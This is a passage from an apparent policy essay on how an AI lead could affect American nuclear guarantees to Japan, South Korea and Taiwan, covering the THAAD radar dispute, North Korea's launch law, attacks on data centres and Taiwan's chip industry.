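Critics doubt that an ally would put much trust in a capability that nobody can prove. The ally would have to believe both that the system worked and that a president would risk American cities on it. Press's position is awkward for the advocates, because he and Lieber have done as much as anyone to argue that nuclear arsenals are becoming vulnerable, yet he shares Jennifer Lind's doubts about fighting a nuclear war for distant allies.

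Deciding whether to keep a build-up secret is also difficult. Pimpale compares a public build-up, which might persuade the adversary to give in without a war, with a covert one, which gives it less chance to prepare. A public build-up would be far more useful to a guarantor because allies could see it, but China could see it too and start developing countermeasures. A covert one would be more likely to succeed in a war but wouldn't reassure Japan before then. The Navy faced the same dilemma over its methods for tracking Soviet submarines.

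A recent discovery in cryptography shows how much allies depend on what the United States tells them. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had informed the American government first, and they withheld both their methods and the names of the algorithms. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the United States had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, and the announcement did not concern nuclear forces. But before 5 December an ally without Britain's access would have had little more than public hints, such as the National Security Agency's appeal on 2 December for sensitive American networks to change their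 encryption faster.

Sharing such secrets more widely would not fully solve the problem, because China might steal the information from any government that learned how the United States tracked Chinese launchers. Washington could tell an ally that the capability existed without explaining it, but the ally would then again be relying on an American assurance, which the capability was meant to make unnecessary.

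The advantage might also be temporary. If the United States could disarm China from 2035 to 2038, and China then built quieter submarines and better decoys, Japan's position would be no better than before, and it would face a larger Chinese arsenal. A Japanese government deciding whether to build its own bomb would have to think about the decades after 2038. The end of this period could also be dangerous, because a president who knew the advantage was about to disappear might be tempted to strike.

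An attempt to build this capability might frighten an adversary years before it reassured an ally. Chinese planners who saw the United States launching radar satellites and building underwater drones would have to consider that these systems might work, even if Japanese planners were not yet confident that they would. Pimpale expects major powers to expand their arsenals and rely more on launch on warning if they merely believe that AI may weaken their deterrents. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly treats both technological progress and beliefs about it as influences on the nuclear risks that governments will take with AI.

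## South Korea and Japan as targets of an adversary that fears being disarmed

A government that thinks the United States could destroy its nuclear weapons on the ground can disperse its mobile launchers in a crisis. Because scattered crews may lose contact with the capital, it may also let local commanders fire without a new order. If its leaders still expect to lose most of the force, what Ellsberg calls their strike threshold falls, and they may launch before an American attack arrives.

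An adversary that fears being disarmed could fire at an ally instead of the United States. The radars, air bases and interceptors that support an American strike are often on allied soil, as the Jupiter missiles were in Turkey, and destroying them might save part of the adversary's arsenal. The adversary may also have more missiles that can reach an ally than can reach the United States. Suppose it has 20 long-range missiles and 80 shorter-range ones, and an American strike would destroy 90% of each. Defences would stop 90% of the missiles fired at the United States but only half of those fired at the ally. If the adversary fired all its surviving long-range missiles at the United States and all its surviving shorter-range ones at the ally, an average of 0.2 would get through to the United States and four to the ally.

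| | Hits on the United States | Hits on the ally |
|---|---|---|
| The American strike comes first | 0.2 | 4 |
| The adversary launches first | 2 | 40 |

Even if the strike goes as planned, the ally can expect four hits while the United States will probably suffer none. If the adversary launches first, the ally suffers forty hits, perhaps more, because a large salvo would probably overwhelm its defences.

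### What China thought an American radar could see

In July 2016 Washington and Seoul announced that American forces would station a battery of Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) interceptors in South Korea to protect the country against North Korean missiles. China objected mainly to the battery's radar, the TPY-2, which it feared would also track Chinese missiles on their way to the United States.

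The radar's location mattered because of the shape of a warhead. In *The Security Dilemma and THAAD Deployment in the ROK* (2016), Li Bin explained that a warhead is a smooth cone that reflects little radar energy from the front but much more from its less even back. A radar in the United States would face the nose of an incoming warhead, but one in South Korea could see the back of a warhead flying over north-eastern China. It might therefore detect the warhead from unusually far away, distinguish it from decoys and give American interceptors more time to shoot.

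The radar could also observe Chinese missile tests. China usually fired these missiles from east to west, partly to avoid alarming South Korea. Li warned that China might now reverse the direction to hide the backs of its warheads from the radar, and that the warheads would then land in the East China Sea and alarm South Korea.

In RSIS's *South Korea's THAAD* (2016), Wu Riqiang of Renmin University in Beijing calculated that the THAAD radar could observe most Chinese missiles aimed at the continental United States, assuming it could detect a warhead at up to 1,500 kilometres. He expected it to leave China's deterrent "undermined, not neutralised". But even a slightly better American defence might have stopped China's retaliation. Seitz and Sukin (2025), in *Deemphasizing Nuclear Weapons in Nuclear Deterrence*, cite a 2020 estimate that only one to three Chinese warheads would have hit the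 continental United States after an American first strike.

Sankaran and Fearey (2017), in *Missile defense and strategic stability*, rejected the Chinese argument. They calculated that the radar had a range of about 800 kilometres on favourable assumptions and 600 on more realistic ones. Even at the longer range, a radar at Pyeongtaek, near Seoul, would have briefly detected a missile on only one of the Chinese flight paths they modelled, and China could have avoided that by firing the missile at a steeper angle. The battery went instead to Seongju, roughly 150 kilometres farther south-east, which if anything weakens China's case.

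Much of the disagreement is about the target's radar cross-section, a measure of how much energy it reflects. A radar's range varies with the fourth root of this cross-section. Sankaran and Fearey's figure of 800 kilometres assumes a cross-section of 0.01 square metres. To be detected at 1,500 kilometres, a warhead would have to reflect about twelve times as much energy. The back of a warhead might reflect that much, but Li's article did not include a figure for it.

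Outsiders also had to guess how the Americans would operate the radar. The Strategist's *The AN/TPY-2 radar and second-strike guarantees* (2017) attributed some of the spread in estimates to the radar's two modes, one of which is meant for use closer to an enemy's launch sites. American officials said the radar in South Korea would operate in the shorter-range mode, but China had no way to hold them to that.

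Li and Wu suggested replacing the TPY-2 with Green Pine, an Israeli radar that South Korea already had. Wu put its range at 500 kilometres, enough to cover North Korea but little of China. But China may not have wanted a technical solution. When the United States offered a technical briefing early in 2016, a Chinese spokesman replied that Beijing did not see the matter "as simply a technical one". Sankaran and Fearey think China's main concern was the growth of the American alliance system. Japan already had two TPY-2 radars, and China had not punished it in any comparable way.

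Wu also warned that, whatever the radar's exact range, China would treat the site as a priority target in any war with the United States, even one that did not concern South Korea.

### What the radar cost South Korea

China first retaliated through diplomacy, suspending high-level defence talks and postponing a visit by South Korea's defence minister (Carnegie Endowment, 2016). It then targeted Lotte, a South Korean conglomerate that gave up a golf course for the THAAD battery in a February 2017 land swap. China accounted for about a quarter of Lotte's overseas sales, according to The Asan Forum's *Chinese Economic Coercion during the THAAD Dispute*. Prospect's *South Korean missile defence has prompted a middle class boycott from Beijing* reports that 67 of Lotte's roughly 100 supermarkets in China closed on official "safety" grounds. China also told its travel agencies to stop selling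 group tours to South Korea.

The Hyundai Research Institute estimated that the dispute over THAAD would cost South Korea $7.5 billion in 2017, or 0.5% of its economic output (China Daily, *THAAD may lead to $7.5b economic loss in 2017, Korean media*, 2017). South Korea's parliamentary budget office put the loss in tourism alone at nearly $7 billion, but cautioned that more visitors from other countries had made up for some of it (Yicai Global, *China's Anti-THAAD Campaign Cost South Korea Almost USD7 Billion*).

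The United States, which owned the radar, suffered nothing similar. Donald Trump suggested in April 2017 that South Korea should pay $1 billion for the battery, though his administration did not insist. That October Seoul told Beijing that it had no plans to accept more THAAD batteries, join an American missile-defence network or form a three-way military alliance with Japan, and relations improved. The battery stayed, but China had discouraged South Korea from accepting anything more.

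### North Korea's law and South Korea's missiles

North Korea has more reason than China to fear a disarming strike, because its arsenal is smaller and its territory is easier to watch. A law its parliament passed on 8 September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un sole command of its nuclear weapons. But if an attack endangers the command system, the law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" under a plan made in advance. It also permits nuclear use if an attack on the leadership, the nuclear command or important strategic sites seems imminent, even if that attack would use only conventional weapons.

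Kim could ignore this law or change it, and he may have meant it largely as a warning. Nobody outside North Korea knows whether its officers could launch without him. But the law gives South Korea reason to worry that killing Kim at the start of a war would set off the nuclear attack that killing him was supposed to prevent.

South Korea's own plans depend on striking quickly. After North Korea shelled Yeonpyeong Island in 2010 and killed four people, Seoul developed Kill Chain, a system for finding North Korean missiles and destroying them, before launch if necessary. Kill Chain is part of a wider "three-axis" system, which Cronin describes in *Asia's Nuclear Reckoning and the Crisis of US Deterrence* as combining defence, pre-emption and punishment. The punishment would include attacks on the North's leaders.

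Conventional counterforce is the use of non-nuclear weapons against an enemy's nuclear forces. Seitz and Sukin want the United States and its Asian allies to rely on it more, with American nuclear weapons in reserve. They argue that threatening a conventional strike is more credible than threatening a nuclear one because it would not cross the nuclear threshold. Seoul would also have a real say, since it owns F-35 fighters and Hyunmoo missiles but has no control over American warheads. They think conventional counterforce would worry China less than nuclear forces do, because conventional missiles cannot reliably destroy Chinese silos.

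Proponents of putting less emphasis on US nuclear weapons concede that this approach could put North Korea under pressure to "use it or lose it". They answer that Pyongyang has mainly feared an American nuclear first strike, and would fear one less if Washington made this change. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law makes this answer less convincing, since under it a conventional attack on Kim could trigger a nuclear response.

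Conventional counterforce also has to work extremely well. Analysts often estimate that North Korea has about 50 warheads, though Cronin cites a South Korean specialist who thinks it has more than 100. If South Korea destroyed 90% of them, far better than the results of the hunt for Iraqi Scuds in 1991, five to ten would remain, and about half of South Koreans live in or around Seoul.

South Korean missiles also worry China. Seitz and Sukin quote an officer in China's missile force who complained in 2010 that a new South Korean cruise missile had a longer range than it needed against the North and could cover many parts of China. Her concern has more basis now. Sohn describes guidelines from 2024 under which American nuclear forces and South Korean conventional forces would operate as a single system. Chinese planners might therefore expect South Korean missiles to take part in an American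 strike on China, and decide to destroy them early.

### Data centres within an adversary's reach

An adversary that fears a decisive AI lead could also attack the computers that would produce it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect this if any country comes close to AI that would let it dominate the rest. They think a rival would begin with spying and hidden sabotage of a model's training, and might go on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, and finally to missiles. Burying a large data centre could make construction take three to five times as long and would not keep out hackers, so they expect states to hold back for fear of sabotage. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

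In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney splits the prediction into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the rival. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, meaning AI better than humans in every strategically important field. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will carry out attacks serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If China carries out such attacks, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen.

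The numbers are not higher because he sees several reasons China might not attack. China may trust its nuclear weapons to protect it even from a country with superintelligence, or it may expect to catch up by stealing American models. AI also improves gradually, so there may never be an obvious moment to attack. Any missile fired at American soil could start a nuclear war.

The last objection is weaker if the data centre is in Japan or South Korea. Delaney notes that China does not seem to have a missile that could hit the United States without looking as though it might be nuclear. It does have hundreds of conventional missiles that can reach American allies in Asia. An attack on Japan would still be an attack on a treaty ally, and would do little to slow American AI while the leading companies train most of their models in the United States. But if China wanted to send a warning or cut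 off computing that American forces were using, it might consider an allied site the less dangerous target. South Korea may soon have more such sites, since OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to explore building data centres there with Samsung and SK.

Iran has already attacked data centres in countries that host American forces. On 1 March 2026, soon after American and Israeli air strikes on Iran began, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, an industry body, called it the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*). Amazon said about 60 services were disrupted (The Record, *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*). The sites were still offline in September (Hindustan Times, *The Gulf's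 AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, 2026). *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) also mentions attacks on data centres in Russia and Ukraine.

Iran's attacks on data centres in the Emirates are poor evidence for Hendrycks and colleagues' prediction, because Iran was retaliating for air strikes, not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence. They are better evidence of how geography affects an adversary's choice of targets. Iran had no missile that could reach the American mainland, so it hit American property in the Gulf. The Emirates have no treaty guarantee like Japan's, but the presence of American troops there did not protect the data centres.

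In April Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE, the $30 billion first phase of an AI campus being built with American companies near Al Dhafra, an air base that hosts American troops. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) describes plans to spread the rest of the campus across the country, add air defences and put some of it underground. These measures would make sense against Iran, but Hendrycks and colleagues would prefer states to agree not to fortify large data centres, because a rival might take fortification as a sign that the owner was preparing to break out of the standoff.

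Refusing to host data centres may have drawbacks too. The Emirates had to cut AI ties with China and invest in American data centres to get American chips. *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026), published in Responsible Statecraft, a magazine critical of American military commitments, argues that Washington made data centres a "loyalty test" for Gulf states and then put them to military use.

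### How Seoul and Tokyo have responded

In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol suggested that South Korea might build its own nuclear weapons if the threat from North Korea grew. The Washington Declaration that April set up a Nuclear Consultative Group, where the American and South Korean governments discuss nuclear planning, and committed them to plan for South Korean conventional support of American nuclear operations. South Korea reaffirmed its promise not to build nuclear weapons. That summer an American missile submarine visited South Korea for the first time in about forty years. As with NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, the ally gained a voice in planning, but the American president still decides whether to use nuclear weapons.

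South Korean public support for nuclear weapons is high, but it depends on how the question is worded. In a 2025 survey by the Asan Institute, a research group in Seoul, 76% of respondents supported an independent arsenal. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs found 71% in favour in December 2021. When it asked people to choose between South Korean weapons and American ones stationed in the country, 67% chose South Korean weapons and 9% chose American ones. The Korea Institute for National Unification found about 60% support in 2023, but support fell below 40% when the question mentioned a likely consequence, such as economic sanctions or the end of the alliance.

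Yoon's successor, Lee Jae Myung, prefers American protection to a South Korean bomb. In *The Future of Extended Deterrence with South Korea*, Hersman (2026) regards Lee's October 2025 agreement with Trump at Gyeongju as a turning point. Trump endorsed South Korea's plan for nuclear-powered attack submarines and promised to support its enrichment of uranium and reprocessing of spent fuel for civilian use. Lee agreed to buy $25 billion of American military equipment by 2030 and to take the leading role in South Korea's conventional defence. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy assigned South Korea "primary responsibility" for deterring North Korea, with "more limited" American support. Sohn points out that the strategy never uses the term "extended deterrence".

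Enrichment and reprocessing plants would bring South Korea closer to being able to build a bomb, because both can produce the material for it. But Hersman warns that the plants would tempt North Korea to attack them before South Korea had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. American warheads stationed in the country would also be vulnerable, because many North Korean and Chinese missiles could reach them. The submarines would be much harder to hit at sea, but they will not carry nuclear weapons.

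Japan has moved more cautiously. Since 1967 its policy has been not to possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country. In November 2025 its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, declined to say whether a new security strategy would keep all three principles. Cronin thinks the Japanese elite now treats nuclear weapons as a matter for contingency planning instead of a taboo, although much of the public remains opposed. A Chinese report has already called Japan a "potential nuclear threat", so even a debate about replacing American protection can give an adversary another reason to watch Japan.

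### Why an ally might still want a patron that can limit damage

Many Japanese specialists worry more about an America that cannot limit the damage from a war with China than about one that can. For *Strategic Stability and Nuclear Salience*, Petersson Ivre (2025) interviewed experts and officials in Tokyo and Seoul in late 2024 and early 2025. The Japanese interviewees feared that the United States would eventually accept mutual vulnerability with China, leaving Beijing freer to attack its neighbours. They wanted Washington to keep escalation dominance, the ability to come out ahead at every level of fighting. A former diplomat said stability for Japan meant an America "strong enough and determined enough" to stop China, North Korea or Russia from attacking.

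Their preference can make sense even if it increases the danger of an early strike. Suppose an ally with a vulnerable patron faces a 10% chance of invasion over the next decade, and an invasion would do it 100 units of harm. A patron able to limit damage is more likely to come to the ally's defence, so the chance of invasion falls to 2%. But the adversary might now strike early out of fear, which would do the ally 200 units of harm. The expected harm from invasion falls from 10 units to 2, so the ally is better off as long as the chance of an early strike stays below 4%.

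An ally has little control over that chance. In 2017 Trump's threats against North Korea frightened Seoul, which promoted a summit between Trump and Kim partly to gain influence over events. A better-protected president might make such threats more freely. Japan and South Korea could reduce the danger by hiding aircraft and launchers or building shelters for their people, but they could not stop Washington from frightening Beijing or Pyongyang.

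The bargain is also better for Japan than for South Korea. Japan is an island country and mainly fears that China will act aggressively because America is afraid to respond. Most South Korean experts are reluctant to join any American effort to deter China. North Korea has artillery within range of Seoul and could still shell the city after losing all its nuclear weapons.

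## Taiwan's chip factories and a patron's need for its partners

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced computer chips, including nearly all of those used to train the leading American AI models. The United States has had no treaty obligation to defend the island since 1980, but many Taiwanese think that American dependence on their chips protects them anyway. If they are right, a patron's interest in a partner (*V*) depends on how much it needs from that partner. A decisive AI lead could then weaken guarantees by letting the patron make for itself what it used to get from others. Taiwan is an early test of this because Washington is already trying to move chip production to the United States.

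### How much depends on Taiwan

The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is a foundry, meaning it makes chips that other companies design. It had 69.9% of the world foundry market in 2025, up from 64.4% the year before, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026). Its share is higher for the newest chips. Engineers label chip generations in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer ones, and Tom's Hardware puts TSMC's share of chips below 10 nanometres at around 90%.

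AI has so far made the world more dependent on Taiwan. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, reported that TSMC's 3-nanometre lines were running at full capacity and that the company had raised its prices by more than 5%.

Taiwanese call this dependence the "silicon shield". They hope it will deter China from invading and give other countries a reason to help if it does. In November 2026 the foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that Taiwan was "indispensable" to American ambitions in AI (China Money Network, *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race*, 2026). David Feith, a former White House official, thinks nobody can take over Taiwan's role for the foreseeable future. But he told a forum in Taipei that he would be concerned by too little investment in asymmetric defence, meaning cheap weapons such as drones that could hold off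 a stronger attacker (Fan, *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*, 2026).

History does not support a simple version of the "silicon shield" argument. The United States promised to defend Taiwan in 1954, more than thirty years before TSMC existed, so it once had reasons to protect the island unrelated to chips. It later ended that promise and has not renewed it, although it now depends on Taiwan far more.

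### Moving production to Arizona

TSMC promised in 2020 to spend $12 billion on factories in Arizona. It had raised the figure to $165 billion by 2025 and $265 billion by July 2026. On 4 December, while Donald Trump was visiting the site, it announced another $100 billion, for a possible total of $365 billion (Stimson (2026), in *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment*).

The American government wanted chip production as well as investment. In September 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said he had asked Taiwan to split production evenly with the United States. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, answered that Taiwan "will not agree" (Liu, in *Taiwan says it will resist pressure from Washington*).

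In January 2026 the two sides settled on a different arrangement, under which Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in the United States and Taiwan would guarantee at least another $250 billion in credit. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* explains how future chip tariffs would favor companies that move production to the United States. While building an American factory, a company could import up to 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity without paying the tariff. After the factory opened, the limit would fall to 1.5 times its capacity. If the company then used its whole allowance and sold all its American output in the United States, 40% of the chips it sold there would be American-made. Lutnick had said he wanted a share of "40% and maybe 50%", so he may get much of what Cheng refused through the tariff.

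A broader trade agreement followed in February and set a general tariff of 15% on Taiwanese goods, subject to review by Taiwan's legislature (USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*). In September the chief operating officer of ASE, a Taiwanese company that packages and tests chips, said of making more chips abroad, "I don't think we have a choice" (AsiaOne's *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles* (2026)).

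Production in Arizona is still small. One factory is making 4-nanometre chips and contributing to TSMC's profits (Chen, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026). It supplies Apple with 100 million chips a year, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). If each wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory prints chips, yields about 500 chips, Apple's order takes about 17,000 wafers a month, compared with TSMC's target of 165,000 a month for its 3-nanometre lines alone. The second Arizona factory should begin making 3-nanometre chips in volume in the second half of 2027, and the fifth, begun on 4 December, has no public production date (GeekRadar, *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab*, 2026).

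Trump told CNBC that 40% to 60% of chip manufacturing would be in the United States by the end of his term in January 2029 (TechNews, *川普再提台灣，稱卸任前 40% 至 60% 晶片製造落腳美國*, 2026). *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026) collects forecasts that are much lower.

| Who made the forecast | What it measures | American share |
|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, a market research firm | World capacity at 16 nanometres and below, 2030 | 24% |
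| ITRI, a Taiwanese research institute | World capacity at 6 nanometres and below, 2029 | 16% |
| Taiwan's economy ministry | TSMC's own advanced capacity, 2030 | 15% |
| Taiwan's economy ministry | TSMC's own advanced capacity, 2036 | 20% |

As Taiwan's representative in Singapore, Tung has a reason to play down the move. His figures also predate the last $200 billion of TSMC's promises. But factories take years to build, so the new money will change the 2036 figure more than the 2030 one. TSMC starts making each new generation of chips in Taiwan and does not expect to make 2-nanometre chips in Arizona until about 2030, when its Taiwanese factories should be one or two generations ahead. So the United States will probably still need Taiwan for the most advanced chips in the early 2030s.

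### Whether dependence is a reason to fight

Lutnick thinks concentrating chip production in Taiwan makes the island harder to defend. If Taiwan makes 95% of the chips, he asked, "how am I gonna get it to protect you?" With half of production at home, he said, the United States would have "the capacity to do what we need to do". The South China Morning Post reported this as a warning that Washington could not guarantee Taiwan's defence unless production moved.

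Hsu Yu-chen, a legislator from Taiwan's opposition, replied that dividing TSMC's most advanced capacity would weaken the shield and deprive Taiwan of its leverage. Jason Hsu, a former legislator now at the Hudson Institute in Washington, wanted Taiwan to make good chips in America and keep the newest generation at home, so that it always had "one more card to play". But he told Michigan Public (2025) that without American security commitments "there's no shield", which implies that chips cannot replace a guarantee.

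A version of the critical-risk formula shows that Lutnick has a point. Suppose the United States would lose 10 units of value if it lost Taiwan, 6 from chips and 4 from everything else, and 1,000 in a nuclear war. If the factories would survive a successful defence of the island, the United States would accept up to a 1% risk of nuclear war. But a war in the strait would probably stop production even if China lost, since the factories rely on imported fuel, chemicals and spare parts. The United States would then lose 6 by standing firm even without a nuclear war (*C* in the first section's formula), and the critical risk would fall to 0.4%.

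| Situation | *V* | *C* | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The factories would survive a war | 10 | 0 | 1% |
| A war would stop the factories | 10 | 6 | 0.4% |
| A war would stop them, but a victorious China might keep selling chips | 7 | 6 | 0.1% |
| The United States makes all its own chips | 4 | 0 | 0.4% |

If fighting is certain to stop the factories, the chips give the United States no added reason to fight, because it would lose them whether or not it joined the war. If China might go on selling chips after a conquest, American dependence on them is a reason to give in. Taiwan's chip industry protects it best before a war, when the United States can still hope to prevent one by arming Taiwan or sending ships.

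The American government's recent conduct does not suggest that its dependence on Taiwan's chips has made it much more committed to the island. The official fact sheets on the 2026 agreements contain no promise to defend Taiwan. In May Trump said he was holding an arms sale to Taiwan "in abeyance" and called it "a very good negotiating chip" with China (Fortune's *Trump thinks Taiwan is a 'very good negotiating chip' with China* (2026)). Trump has bargained with many allies in this way, so his treatment of Taiwan may reflect his own habits more than any effect of chip dependence.

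Another worry is that the Arizona factories will strengthen the American commitment too much. In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, Lyle Goldstein (2026) fears that TSMC's investment may come to look like "a large bribe" to secure American protection. He argues that the United States should not fight a "highly motivated nuclear China" over interests that matter little to most Americans.

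### The side that cares more

Goldstein is applying an old theory. In *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy* (1974), the political scientists Alexander George and Richard Smoke studied eleven crises between 1948 and 1963, two of them over islands held by Taiwan. They thought earlier theorists had paid too much attention to how a government signals a commitment and too little to whether it has interests that make the commitment worth keeping. An adversary studies those interests, and if it concludes that it is more strongly motivated than the guarantor, it will look for a way to challenge the commitment at a risk it can control, such as a blockade it can lift.

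Robert Jervis thought nuclear superiority was useless once both sides had second-strike forces, and he expected the side that cared more to hold out longer in a crisis. In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), he argued that this usually favours the side defending the status quo, because people will run greater risks to keep what they have than to gain something new. This was reassuring for NATO, since the Soviet Union would have been the side trying to gain something new if it attacked West Germany.

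The theory is harder to apply to Taiwan. The United States would be defending an arrangement that has lasted for decades, but Chinese leaders regard the island as territory they have already lost and might see its formal independence as a further loss. China is also much closer to the island. If both governments think they are defending the status quo, each may expect the other to give way, and the theory cannot predict which will.

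### What past threats show about trade and arms

Paul Huth and Bruce Russett tested some of these ideas in *What Makes Deterrence Work?* (1984). They found 54 cases between 1900 and 1980 in which one state seemed ready to attack another and a third state, the defender, threatened to respond. They counted deterrence as successful in 31. Success was more likely when the defender traded heavily with the threatened state and supplied many of its weapons. Having forces nearby also helped. Nuclear weapons made only a marginal difference, and a formal alliance was, surprisingly, associated with failure.

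Taiwan has no alliance, but it is America's fourth-largest trading partner and buys most of its weapons from the United States, so this finding seems to be good news for it. However, trade may only be a sign of a close relationship. The study does not show that defenders fought because they needed the goods, or that a defender would lose interest if it started making them itself.

Huth's later work gave the idea less support. *Extended Deterrence and the Prevention of War* (1988) examined 58 cases between 1885 and 1984 and no longer found trade and arms sales to be prominent factors. It mattered more whether the defender could quickly bring enough force to deny the attacker a fast victory, and whether the defender bargained firmly without provoking the other side.

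In 1990, Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Stein re-examined the histories of the 54 cases and accepted fewer than a quarter as cases of deterrence. In many of the supposed successes they found no evidence that the attacker had meant to attack, and in others they thought Huth and Russett had confused the attacker with the defender. Huth and Russett answered that a threat can also deter a government that has not yet decided whether to attack. That is reasonable, but historians seldom find a document recording what an undecided government would otherwise have done. With so few cases, judging a few of them differently could change the results.

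James Fearon, another political scientist, raised a different problem in 1994. An adversary can see in advance how much a patron trades with an ally and whether they have a treaty. If it issues a challenge anyway, it has probably decided that the prize is worth the risk, and will be hard to stop. Strong interests may therefore prevent most challenges and still be associated with failure to stop those that occur. This would explain the odd result about alliances, but it should also apply to trade, where Huth and Russett found the opposite. Their study is weak evidence that a patron's needs make its promises work, and weaker evidence that the promises fail when the needs disappear.

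### What an AI leader would still need

Chips are one of several things a patron with an AI lead would get from its allies. The table gives a rough judgement of how AI would change the patron's need for each, first while AI is still spreading through the economy, and then if AI can do most research and run most factories.

| What allies supply | Until about 2030 | In the 2030s and after |
|---|---|---|
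| Advanced chips | Rises | Falls as American factories open |
| Chip-making machines and materials | Rises | Falls slowly |
| Memory chips | Rises | Falls |
| Energy and sites for data centres | Rises | Depends on how fast the patron can build at home |
| Bases | Rises | Falls if long-range weapons become cheap |
| Sensors on the ground | Rises | Falls as satellites replace them |
| Intelligence | Less need for analysts, more for access | Probably falls |
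| Markets | Rises | Falls as a share of the patron's economy |
| Legitimacy | Little change | Probably rises |

The chip-making machines may be the hardest to replace. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns, and it depends on mirrors from Germany. AI could help American engineers design a substitute, but they would still have to build it, test it and find suppliers for thousands of precise parts. SMIC, China's largest foundry, has to make its advanced chips without these machines, which lowers its yields and raises its costs.

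The United States also needs the Netherlands and Japan to keep refusing to sell their best chipmaking machines to China. If the American lead is only a few months, this refusal may help preserve it. An ally that can end the lead by changing its export rules has some leverage over its patron, at least until China can make the machines itself.

South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need. An American company, Micron, makes some too, so the United States could replace South Korea as a supplier sooner than it could replace the Netherlands. The United States has plenty of gas and sunlight for energy, but it can't connect new power plants and data centres quickly. The Gulf states and others have offered to do this faster, though the United States could do without their help if AI and robots speed up construction.

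The United States' military need for its partners would probably also rise at first. Cheap drones have short ranges, so bases in Japan would become more valuable as launch sites. Satellites and cheap long-range missiles could later do much of the same work, but the satellite networks that Pimpale describes would not be ready until the mid-2030s. AI can already do much of the translation and sorting of intercepted messages, so the United States may need fewer allied analysts. It would still want listening posts close to China and cooperation from governments whose territory its rivals' communications cross.

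Foreign customers help to pay for AI's expensive chips and data centres, so American companies want to sell their services everywhere. Allies are the customers least likely to prefer a Chinese supplier. But if AI made the American economy several times larger, exports to Japan or Germany would matter less to the United States.

Of the things the United States needs from its partners, AI is least likely to supply legitimacy, meaning other countries' willingness to accept American leadership. Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and their materials, has 25 signatories, including the European Union, Japan and South Korea. A country that frightened everyone else might need such partners more, to stop the rest from combining against it. It might also decide that it could coerce its partners. Even a useful partner may get little status. The State Department lists Taiwan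 only as a "Non-Signatory Participant".

Most of these needs rise before they fall, so allies have the most to bargain with now. But a promise the patron makes because it needs Dutch machines or Taiwanese chips in 2028 may be hard to believe in 2040.

### Interests that AI would not remove

A patron may have reason to defend a partner it does not need, because keeping rivals out of a place can matter more to it than using the place. In January 1950 the American secretary of state left South Korea out when he described his country's defence perimeter in Asia, and the United States got almost nothing from South Korea. Yet when North Korea invaded that June, Harry Truman sent troops within days because he did not want communist governments to think they could take territory by force.

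Taiwan's location gives it this kind of value. In a 2022 article in *International Security*, Brendan Green and Caitlin Talmadge argued that controlling the island would help China watch American ships across the Philippine Sea and give its submarines direct access to deep water. Those effects would matter more to a patron trying to disarm China, because Chinese missile submarines would be harder to follow in the open Pacific than in the South China Sea. If an AI lead made American planners hope to find every Chinese submarine, they could become more determined to keep China from taking Taiwan.

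Many Americans also want to protect Taiwan because it is a democracy of 23 million people. Values have often been too weak a reason to fight. The United States sympathised with Hungary in 1956 but did not intervene. However, a war with the Soviet Union would have been extremely dangerous, and values might count for more if AI had removed most of the danger of fighting.

In the earlier example, Taiwan was worth 4 to the United States for reasons other than chips. If AI cut the damage from a nuclear war to 100, the critical risk would be 4% even if America made all its own chips, four times the highest figure in the table. The guarantee would weaken to a critical risk below 1% only if Taiwan's value apart from chips were below 1. The effect of an AI lead thus depends heavily on how much of *V* comes from needs that AI can meet.

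The outcome for Taiwan also depends on whether the United States comes to need it less before becoming less vulnerable to Chinese nuclear weapons. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that advanced AI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability, for much the same reasons as Lalwani and Winter-Levy. If he is right, the United States may come to need Taiwan less while its own cities remain just as exposed, and the critical risk stays at 0.4%. Even if he is wrong, any means of disarming China is probably a decade away, while the Arizona factories are already opening, so for much of the 2030s the United States could need Taiwan less without being any safer itself.

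### What the factories are worth to China

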